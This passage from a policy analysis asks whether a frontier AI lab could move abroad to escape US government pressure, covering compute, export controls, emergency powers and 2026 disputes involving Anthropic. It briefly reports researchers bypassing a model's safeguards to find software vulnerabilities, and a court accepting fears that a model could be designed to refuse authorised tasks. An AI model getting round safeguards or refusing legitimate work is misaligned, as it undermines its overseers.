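A move might also take too long to help. If a foreign data centre had its permits in December 2026, the Carnegie timelines imply that it would start operating in October 2028 in the UAE, October 2029 in the UK and June 2030 in Germany. The current US presidential term ends in January 2029. A lab trying to escape one administration's demands would therefore spend most or all of that administration's remaining time waiting for the data centre, and the next administration might drop the demands.

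### Leicht's case, eight months later

In March 2026 Leicht argued that no group of Western democracies could offer Anthropic enough compute in time. He compared the roughly 57,000 AI chips in EuroHPC, the EU's network of public supercomputers, with the about one million Trainium 2 chips that Amazon was supplying to Anthropic.

The figure of a million chips matches Albergotti's report, but the chips were not all on one campus. Leicht's figure of 2.2 GW is for a planned build. Even if every EuroHPC chip matched an Nvidia H100, the network would have had less than 5 percent of the compute that Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

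Leicht's comparison exaggerates the gap because EuroHPC leaves out private data centres. Grimm puts Europe's share of the world's compute at 6 percent. Applied to the 20.2 million H100e that chip makers had sold through 2025, that share would be about 1.2 million H100e, almost exactly what Anthropic was using. Leicht's conclusion still holds, because hosting Anthropic at its 2025 size would have taken essentially all of Europe's AI chips.

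Anthropic has since ordered far more. At the end of 2025 it had $54.6 billion of computing commitments it could not cancel. By November 2026 its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, came to about $895 billion. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists agreements for up to 5 GW with Amazon and another 5 GW with Google and Broadcom.

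Europe's public plans have moved more slowly. The European Commission wants to support up to five "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. It received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, but a year later it still hadn't issued the formal call for proposals, and construction hadn't begun. If each chip used as much power as OpenAI's first chips in Texas, the five sites would need a little over 1 GW in total, about as much as Anthropic's Indiana campus has now. Grimm blames the slow progress partly on the lack of a customer, because companies such as Siemens and SAP don't need that much compute. A frontier lab would, but the gigafactories would still take time to build.

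Leicht also expected Anthropic to want to be the first big AI lab on the stock market, and thought that moving would force it to start again on a foreign exchange with less capital, while OpenAI listed first. Anthropic did list first. It began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after raising more than $107 billion from the share sale and a private placement, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

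The listing removes part of Leicht's argument, because Anthropic has already won the race to go public. Moving its legal seat abroad would not necessarily cut it off from American investors, since Nasdaq lists foreign companies, including ASML. Public shareholders would also struggle to stop a move, because the seven founders together control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters.

Anthropic will still need capital markets. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, so it now has somewhat under $240 billion. That easily covers the $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year. But about half of its total commitments are due through 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That half comes to some $450 billion. If revenue keeps growing, it may cover what the cash doesn't. If not, Anthropic will have to borrow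 or sell more shares, and a move abroad would make its revenue least certain just when investors were deciding whether to lend.

Leicht also doubts that Anthropic would accept even a temporary setback, because it believes that the next few years will decide who leads in AI. The prospectus supports him. As Zvi reads it, Anthropic's central plan is to use its models to build better models, and the company warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company that believes this will see each month of delay as a serious loss.

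### Where could a lab go?

The table compares four destinations. The construction times come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

| Destination | Capacity and plans | Approval to first operation | Sources of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Less than 5 percent of world AI compute in 2025; up to five gigafactories planned | Two to three years in France; 42 months in Germany | €109 billion of AI investment commitments in France |
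| United Kingdom | 720 MW site in Northumberland, due to open in 2030 and finish in 2036 | 34 months | London's stock market, which has less capital than New York's |
| Canada | Hydroelectric power for new sites | About two to three years | Large pension funds |
| Gulf states | Stargate UAE: 1.4 GW by about January 2028, eventually 5 GW | 22 months in the UAE, before any delay from war | State investment funds, such as the UAE's MGX |

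The UAE is the strongest of the four on speed and planned capacity. Its government can order state-owned utilities to prioritise AI, whereas an American developer may have to deal with several utilities, regulators and landowners. Stargate UAE's first phase could hold about 1.7 million H100e if it matched the density of the Texas campus, well over what Anthropic used in 2025. But the project was designed for OpenAI, so another lab would have to outbid OpenAI or wait for later phases. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. A lab that moved its only large campus to the UAE would face a risk of attack that no American site does.

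Europe has plenty of money in principle, but it is hard to get anyone to commit enough of it to one site. Norway's state pension fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's main investment fund, and Europe's listed companies are worth about €16 trillion. The Indiana campus has cost about $39 billion for its first gigawatt, so France's €109 billion would pay for less than 3 GW even if all of it went into similar sites. Grimm points out that EU member states compete to host such projects and that governments are unlikely to accept the financial risk.

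Expensive power is a smaller obstacle. Grimm gives typical prices of $90 per megawatt-hour in Europe and $48 in the US. In the Carnegie model, a price increase of that size would cost a 100 MW data centre about $390 million over its life, only a little more than a six-month delay would cost. European copyright and data laws may matter more to a lab because they make it harder to train models there, though serving customers from Europe is easier.

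Canada looks underrated. It ranks close to Finland in the Carnegie model, with cheap power and a cool climate, and Vancouver is in the same time zone as San Francisco. But it has no campus of the right size under construction. Grid connections are slower in the UK, where developers wait roughly three years in Scotland and five or more in much of the rest of the country, although the government has promised faster connections in designated "AI Growth Zones".

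Pooling these places would be of limited help. Stargate Norway, the Northumberland site, a planned 1 GW supercomputer in France and all five gigafactories would together provide about 3.3 GW, while Anthropic has agreements for up to 10 GW elsewhere. Europe has other projects, including data centres that the French lab Mistral is funding in France and Sweden. But several of the large projects have no firm start date, and one already has OpenAI as its customer.

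### Does the old hardware matter after two years?

All this may give too much weight to the machines a lab already has. Chips age quickly, and labs buy so many new ones that the existing stock soon becomes a small part of the total. OpenAI's compute roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. If a lab keeps growing at that rate, its current machines will make up only a ninth of its compute in two years, and that is all it would lose by abandoning them then. On this view, the location of the next machines is what matters, and a lab can still choose it.

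Existing commitments limit how much compute a lab could move abroad and how soon. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, and many of its contracts run into the 2030s. A new site abroad would take about two years to open, even in the UAE, so a lab that decided in December 2026 to put all its uncommitted compute overseas would see little benefit before late 2028. Some later purchases are less settled. Anthropic expects to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on further Google-designed chips delivered between 2028 and 2031, but the amount will depend on how much capacity the suppliers make available.

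Fast growth also makes the new country's task harder. If Anthropic's compute tripled each year from the end of 2025, by the end of 2027 the company would need the equivalent of about 8.6 GW at the density of the Texas campus, well above the 5 GW planned for Stargate UAE. Drawing 8.6 GW all year would use about 75 terawatt-hours of electricity, over 9 percent of what the Gulf states generated in 2023.

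If growth slows, a smaller country could keep up, but the old machines would still matter. A lab whose compute only doubled over two years would still have half of it in the data centres it wanted to leave. The objection is stronger at intermediate growth rates. If compute grew fourfold over two years, the old machines would be a quarter of the total and the lab would need a little under 4 GW, which the UAE might be able to supply by around 2030 if OpenAI didn't use that capacity.

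A lab that wants the option of leaving has to start placing new compute abroad years before it needs to go. Leicht favours expansion into allied democracies, which would put compute abroad, but he wants it to make the American industry more resilient rather than to prepare labs to leave.

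## Could the US government stop a lab from leaving?

The US government could almost certainly stop a frontier lab from moving abroad entirely. The president can tighten export controls and block foreign transactions without a vote in Congress, and nobody can move a million chips in secret. A smaller move would be harder to stop in time. Under the rules in force in early December 2026, a lab could probably move its legal seat to Canada and copy its model weights there without asking for a licence.

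### Woodruff's argument

In an essay for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Anders Woodruff makes the fullest case that labs are stuck. He starts from the premise that a lab can escape the US government's leverage only by taking its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it.

Woodruff argues that the executive branch can block most of a lab's move on its own under existing law. Export controls cover the chips, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers the money and the intellectual property, which leaves only the employees free to go. People who break these laws can go to prison.

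He also thinks the lab couldn't leave before the government noticed. Hundreds or thousands of people would have to coordinate, and any bank, shipping company or cloud provider that helped them would face legal trouble too. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier lab would have to move millions. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the compute smuggled into China through 2025 totaled little more than half of what Anthropic alone was using at the end of that year.

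A desperate lab might leave the US without its assets. Woodruff expects it would then lose its competitive position unless it was already far ahead. It would lose its American chips, investors and bank accounts, and every international bank that wanted to do business in the US would have to refuse to serve it. If it took its weights illegally, the theft would be easy to spot, because a very capable model would appear abroad with no large training run to explain it.

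The last premise is that the government would want to use these powers. Woodruff compares a frontier lab's departure to Lockheed Martin, the weapons manufacturer, announcing a move to Canada. He expects front-page coverage, alarm among security officials and pressure on the president to take drastic measures. The White House had already called AI dominance a "national security imperative" in its July 2025 AI Action Plan.

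Most of this argument concerns powers the government could use rather than rules that already apply. A lab that began to leave before the government acted might complete much of the move, depending on what the law covers today.

### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main US export rules for civilian goods and technology, including those with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) counts any shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner" as an export, even if nothing is sold. A lab would be exporting if it trucked its own servers to Toronto, and so would an engineer who uploaded a file to a computer there. A change of owner alone counts as an export only for spacecraft.

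Many exports need no licence; whether one is required depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. For advanced AI chips, Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that exporters already needed a licence for about 40 countries, and that a rule of November 2026 added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters also need a licence to supply a company headquartered in China or another restricted country, wherever the chips are going. Canada is not one of these countries, so a lab that owned its chips could apparently drive them across the border lawfully until the government changed the rule. The president can order that change at any time.

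The EAR can also apply when nothing leaves the country. If a company in the US releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, this counts as a deemed export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release to include showing someone the technology and talking or writing to them about it. If a lab would need a licence to send a certain chip design to India, it would also need one before explaining the design to an Indian citizen on a temporary visa in its San Francisco office. The deemed export rule doesn't cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs.

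The foreign direct product rule can extend US licence requirements to goods made abroad if the manufacturer used American technology or equipment, which chip makers find very hard to avoid. The rule can therefore cover chips shipped from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to Canada, even though they never enter the United States. BIS has repeatedly added to the rule, as in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

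Woodruff relies on this to argue that even a lab with data centres abroad could not escape, because the US could force chip makers to stop supplying it. The US has used export controls this way against the Chinese company Huawei. Doing the same to a Canadian lab would probably require BIS to extend the rule to Canada or put the lab on its list of restricted parties.

### Emergency powers after the tariff ruling

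IEEPA, which Congress passed in 1977, is much broader. Under the United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, the president may block or prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". The powers also cover foreign exchange transactions and the export of money or securities.

To use these powers, the president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. Each new threat requires a new declaration. The president must consult Congress where possible and report to it immediately, but doesn't need its consent.

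When a lab's own leaders in San Francisco have decided to leave, the hardest condition to meet is that the threat must have a foreign source. Woodruff notes that presidents have interpreted this condition broadly and thinks it would probably cover frontier AI falling outside US control. A president could say that the threat is a foreign government gaining access to the technology. That argument would be easier to make for a move to the Gulf than for one to Canada.

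People who wilfully break an IEEPA order face up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction, so an illegal transfer of $10 billion could cost the sender another $20 billion. Federal law also protects anyone who obeys an order in good faith from being sued for it. An American cloud company could therefore cut off a lab on the president's instructions without owing damages for breach of contract, which removes one of the main reasons it might resist.

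A Supreme Court ruling in February 2026 narrowed the president's powers but would give a departing lab little help. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, six of the nine justices held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" imports. The majority replied that tariffs are a form of tax, that Congress grants taxing powers only explicitly, and that none of the powers listed in IEEPA is a power to raise revenue. An order that stops a lab from transferring its assets raises no revenue, and IEEPA does list powers to block and prohibit transfers and exports. Woodruff distinguishes the tariff case on the same ground.

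Three of the six justices in the majority, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the president needs clear permission from Congress to claim a power of great economic and political importance. They rejected any exception for emergency laws, and they counted the fact that no earlier president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs as a reason to rule against them. A lab could argue that using the Act to keep an American company at home is equally new. But the other three justices in the majority thought the doctrine unnecessary, and the remaining three dissented. The lab would have to persuade all three who relied on the doctrine and at least two others, and the Act's wording would favor the government.

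A long court case could harm even a lab with a good legal argument. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs but put their decisions on hold, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled (Congressional Research Service, 2026). That ruling came about a year after the first tariffs. A lab in the middle of a move might not survive a year with its assets frozen, even if it eventually won.

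### Larch moves to Canada

Suppose Larch, the imaginary Delaware lab with staff in San Francisco and rented chips in Ohio, tries to leave. Its shareholders exchange their shares for shares in a new Canadian parent company. Larch copies its model weights to a data centre in Montreal but keeps renting the chips in Ohio.

**The new parent company.** The EAR don't cover the first step, because they treat a transfer of ownership as an export only for spacecraft. IEEPA could cover it, since the share exchange would give a Canadian company an interest in Larch. The president would first have to declare an emergency, and Larch could ask a court to decide whether a company changing its legal seat is a foreign threat.

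Completing the exchange weakens Larch's position because it brings more of the company's business under the president's power to block transactions. Larch was wholly American before, but its parent is now a foreign national with an interest in everything Larch owns, including its bank accounts and its contract for the chips in Ohio. An American lab with foreign shareholders is already partly exposed to this power, but moving its legal seat abroad would leave no doubt that the power applies.

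Export controls have traditionally not covered renting compute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes older guidance in which BIS reasoned that a cloud company sends its customer no goods, software or technology. The November 2026 rule departs from this guidance, but it covers data centres abroad that serve companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries. Larch is Canadian and its chips are in Ohio, so the rule doesn't apply to it.

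The rule's legality is also uncertain. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it explicit authority over this kind of access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale doubts that BIS already has the authority for everything in the rule. If a court struck down the rule for lack of authority, BIS would have even less basis for acting against Larch, whose case is further from the purpose of export controls than a Chinese company's.

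The Remote Access Security Act could bring Larch's arrangement under the EAR. The bill would cover a foreign person's use of a US-controlled item over a network from another location, according to a summary on CongressDocket, a website that tracks bills. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that a foreign person can be a company under US export rules. Larch's engineers in Montreal, who work for a Canadian company and log in to machines in Ohio, seem to fit. BIS could restrict this use only if it might pose a "serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

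The gap in the EAR makes little practical difference, because the president could use IEEPA to order the cloud company to suspend Larch's account. A lab could probably move to Europe and keep using US data centres, as some critics of Woodruff's argument say, and the government might even allow it, but the lab would not have gained the independence it left for.

Copying a model's weights to Montreal is an export, since the file leaves the country, but it may not need a licence. In January 2025 BIS added certain model weights to its list of controlled items for the first time. According to King & Spalding, the control covered unpublished weights from models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS soon announced that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Nothing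 seems to have replaced the control on weights.

The withdrawn rule would have fit a case like Larch's well. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, guidance issued with the rule warned American cloud companies to look for signs of diversion when they trained an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and then handed over the weights. The rule also extended the foreign direct product rule to weights. If Larch had later trained a new model in Canada, the US could have claimed control over that model too, because the chips would contain American technology.

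Woodruff writes that moving a lab's intellectual property would be illegal. For model weights, this appears to be true only after the government has acted. It could act quickly. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, apparently with no listing of model weights in force. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

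But copying a file is faster still. If Larch's model had two trillion weights of one byte each, a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send it to Montreal in about 27 minutes. Labs that serve customers from data centres abroad must already keep copies of their weights there. Once Larch had a copy in Canada, the US government could punish the company or restrict further use of the model, but it could not undo the transfer.

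IEEPA is an uncertain way to stop the copying. The president may not use it to restrict exports of "information or informational materials", a category that includes publications, films and CD-ROMs in any format. The list doesn't mention model weights. Larch would argue that weights are information because they are a file of numbers, while the government would argue that they work more like a machine than a book. In the past, the Treasury has also excluded material from this exemption if it was not yet complete at the time of the transaction, so the exemption might protect finished weights but not a model Larch had yet to train.

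The exemption does not cover materials that the government already controls for export on certain security and foreign policy grounds. BIS could probably take weights out of the exemption by putting them back on its control list, though this exception refers to parts of an older export control law, and Larch could dispute how it applies today. Listing the weights would also let BIS require a licence directly, so the government might not need IEEPA for them.

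Larch would then have its weights in Canada but few chips of its own to run them on. It could lawfully buy more under current rules, but it might have trouble in Brazil, Malaysia and the other three countries covered by the new licence requirement. The requirement exempts companies with a US headquarters or a US-headquartered parent, and Larch would lose this exemption if it moved its head office as well as its legal seat.

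The November rule may also weaken the protection a lab gets from having chips already installed abroad. The rule requires a foreign data centre to get a new authorisation if it starts selling too much compute to restricted companies, even for chips it imported lawfully. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. It has applied this idea only to customers from China and other restricted countries, but it could try to write a similar rule for a lab it wanted to punish.

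### Could the staff simply go?

Employees are the hardest part of a lab for the government to keep in the country. IEEPA does not let the president restrict ordinary travel, including payments for living expenses abroad, or personal communication that transfers nothing of value, so a researcher can resign, fly to Toronto and take another job.

The EAR once seemed to place tighter limits on researchers who moved abroad. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) listed applying abroad "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States" as one way of releasing technology. The current list omits this. A researcher who explained controlled technology to a Canadian colleague would still be releasing it and might need a licence, but using only her general skills would not count as a release.

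Woodruff accepts that people could leave with their private money, but doubts that they would remember enough to compete with the American labs. He also expects a mass departure to provoke a much stronger political response than the current trickle of researchers going abroad.

He may underestimate how much knowledge a lab's staff can take with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and made it one of OpenAI's main rivals within a few years, but they did so in the United States, with American investors and cloud companies. Mistral, the French lab founded by former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers, is in a position closer to the one emigrants would face. It buys American chips without objection from the US government, but it remains well behind the US frontier labs. The government probably can't stop a lab's staff from starting again abroad, but it may not need to if a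 new lab takes years to find the money and compute to catch up.

### Would Washington really do it?

Woodruff gives three reasons to think the Trump administration might imprison executives for moving a lab to Toronto, even though it allowed Nvidia to sell fairly advanced chips to China in 2025 and early 2026. Chip sales earn profits and tax revenue in the United States, whereas a departing lab would take some of both with it. Officials can defend chip sales as a way to make the world depend on American technology, but they have no such defence for losing a company's headquarters. And the government can restrict chip sales later if AI becomes more important, but it would struggle to force a lab to come back.

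The third reason is the strongest, because it gives even a relaxed government a reason to act early. The first is weaker for a partial move like Larch's. While Larch still rents chips in Ohio, the American company that supplies them earns money from it and has a reason to lobby against any order to cut Larch off. Amazon and Google expect Anthropic to pay them well over $200 billion, so they would have a lot to lose if the government froze Anthropic's accounts.

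Lobbying of this kind has worked before. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in 2025 Nvidia, with the White House's support, persuaded Congress to drop a measure that would have given American buyers priority for its chips. Officials also do not always agree. BIS said the November rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it.

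Washington has since become stricter. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach three measures to the annual defence bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. Eastland reports that they target China's access to chips and chip-making equipment, and that the defence bill has passed every year for half a century. Senator Elizabeth Warren said one aim was to tag every chip that leaves the country so that officials can tell where it goes. Tagging would make it even harder to move a lab's hardware secretly.

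Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes support in both parties for tighter chip controls after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese spy. Both developments make Congress less likely to defend a lab that wanted to leave. But nearly all of the new strictness is about China, so it is weak evidence of how officials would treat a move to a close ally.

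If a lab moved to an allied country, Woodruff expects the US to use narrower sanctions, such as prosecuting the lab's leaders or denying it particular American services. He points out that the US has pressured foreign banks to disclose Americans' holdings, threatened allies over chip exports to China, and used sanctions to make European companies stop trading with Iran. In these cases the US wanted its allies to help enforce rules against tax evasion or a hostile country. Stopping a company from moving to Canada would target the ally itself, which Canada's government would probably resent much more. The June 2026 order to Anthropic is better evidence for Woodruff's view, since it covered all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries.

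The government would very likely act against an open attempt to move a whole lab to the Gulf. It would probably also act against a similar move to Canada, though perhaps only after trying to negotiate. It might well not intervene if a lab changed its legal seat but kept its staff in San Francisco and continued to rent American chips, because the government would have lost little of its control.

### Bills that would change the position

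The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. It is not among the three measures in the defence bill that Eastland names. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

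A Senate version would cover fewer services. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, criticises that bill for defining cloud infrastructure too narrowly and recommends a broader definition. If Congress agreed on a narrow definition, Larch might be able to access the chips in Ohio in a way the law didn't cover.

Another proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would hardly affect a departing lab. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June 2026 to let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Reporting would be voluntary. Officials would presumably already know that Larch had become Canadian, so a report from its cloud provider would add little.

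Legislators have also proposed emergency shutdown powers. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) counts the AI Kill Switch Act among more than 1,800 AI bills introduced in 46 state legislatures by July 2026. A state law of this kind could affect a lab's operations in that state, but it would not give the president a new way to keep the lab in the country. A federal executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework in which labs let the government examine powerful models for 30 days before release, but the order contains no general power to shut a lab down.

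A mandatory shutdown law could make leaving more attractive. A lab that feared a shutdown would want its compute outside American territory, where US officials could not simply have the electricity cut off. If the law also covered American cloud companies' data centres abroad, the lab would have to rent from a foreign company.

### Why blocking is easier than nationalising

Keeping a lab in the country requires much less legal authority than taking it over. An order that freezes a transaction leaves the lab's shares, chips and weights with their owners. Nationalisation would transfer them to the government, and the president can't normally do that without Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, even during the Korean War. Woodruff adds that the parts of the Defense Production Act that would have allowed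 such a seizure have expired.

IEEPA makes the same distinction. The president can block foreign-linked property in any declared emergency that meets the Act's conditions, but can confiscate it only when the US is at war or a foreign country or foreign nationals have attacked it. Even then, the president can confiscate only the property of foreign persons, organisations or countries that took part in or helped with the hostilities. The fighting with Iran in 2026 would not have allowed the president to confiscate a Canadian-owned lab that was not involved.

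Nationalisation would also be expensive. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. For Anthropic, that could be well over a trillion dollars. Blocking the company's departure would cost the government far less up front, although a long freeze would harm the lab's customers and investors, and the owners might sue.

The government gets much less in return. It can prevent a lab from taking its assets away, but it can't make researchers do good work or stay in their jobs. Beyond blocking, IEEPA also lets the president "direct and compel" the use of property with a foreign interest. A president might try to use this power to give orders to a lab that had moved its legal seat to Canada. Larch would probably argue that such orders amounted to nationalisation, and the tariff ruling gives some reason to think that judges would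 be receptive.

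## What did the US government's actions against Anthropic in 2026 show?

The US government pressured Anthropic twice in 2026. Neither action took away any of the company's chips, and only the second changed what the company did. In March the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from military work because the company would not drop two restrictions on how its models could be used. Anthropic sued, kept the restrictions and went on growing. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and within three weeks the company had added a safeguard and promised officials earlier access to future models.

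### The dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in March 2025 under a special usage policy for government customers. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that July, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. In September the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then gave up every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the court filing that gives this account.

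The Pentagon describes a wider disagreement. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC in November 2026 that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He may have meant the earlier, broader terms, but the two sides evidently still disagree about what Anthropic refused.

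On 27 February 2026, just before the war with Iran began, President Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for companies tied to foreign adversaries, and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", as *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (2026) reports.

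Hegseth's announcement could have cut Anthropic off from its compute, because Amazon and Google, which supply much of it, also sell cloud services to the Pentagon. If Hegseth had enforced it as worded, both companies would have had to choose between the military and one of their largest customers. A government might therefore be able to separate a lab from its chips through its own purchasing rules, without export controls or emergency powers.

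The formal notice of 4 March was much narrower. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reported in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. He had an obvious interest in reassuring customers, but he also pointed out that the law behind the notice requires the least restrictive means of protecting the supply chain. The cloud companies seem to have shared his view, since Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments to Google and Amazon cover periods that began in April and May, weeks after the notice.

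### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns contracts for military information systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, could lead to a ban across civilian agencies after a review, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

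A federal court in California suspended the § 3252 designation on 26 March and struck it down in August. Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She found that officials wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government and had no articulable reason to think the company would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

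The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend the § 4713 designation and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic had argued that the law is about sabotage, so the Pentagon needed to show bad intent. The majority disagreed, reading the law's phrase "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which makes a supplier's motives irrelevant.

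ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that, on that reading, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after deployment. But HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it.

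Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Her objection seems strong to an outsider because every AI developer decides during training what its model will refuse to do. The majority's reading could therefore cover almost any lab that sells to the Pentagon and has a usage policy.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties backed the request, warning of a threat to all defence contractors (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026). The government opposed it on 18 November.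 Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Until the court decides otherwise, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can forbid contractors from using it on Pentagon work. The ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

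### What the designation cost each side

The Pentagon threatened to withhold its own business and that of its contractors, and Anthropic could afford to lose both. The Pentagon's own business was worth $200 million, a little more than one day's revenue at the company's third-quarter rate, and the contractors' business was presumably worth more. Anthropic's executives said the designation could cost billions of dollars, and the company warns in its prospectus of possible "material revenue losses", according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

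These warnings may overstate the harm, because Anthropic was suing over it and had to disclose risks to investors. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation, and its stock market listing went ahead with the designation still in place. The company might have grown faster without the dispute, but it could clearly bear the damage.

Anthropic gave up very little in return. Amodei apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post and offered the military Claude at nominal cost while it switched to other models, but he kept both restrictions.

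The Pentagon's dependence on Claude made its threat less convincing. It had used the model in classified systems and, after talks collapsed, kept using it to support operations in the Iran war. Amodei's offer of continued support was valuable because removing a working tool in wartime is disruptive. But the Pentagon could turn to a rival. It announced a deal with OpenAI around the time it threatened Anthropic, so Anthropic couldn't count on being irreplaceable.

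### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

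Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions in his letter but threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026), which describes a copy seen by Bloomberg. Older models stayed available, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had introduced in April.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this affected hundreds of millions of people. Running the models from data centres abroad would not have helped, because the order applied to the company and its foreign users wherever the chips were.

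The government acted after learning of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do this too, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was testing its own product, but if its results are right, the report revealed little danger that models already on the market didn't pose.

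The immediate loss of sales was probably manageable. Anthropic took in about $11.5 billion in the second quarter, or about $127 million a day, so even losing all revenue for 18 days would have cost about $2.3 billion. The actual loss was surely much smaller, because customers could still use the other models.

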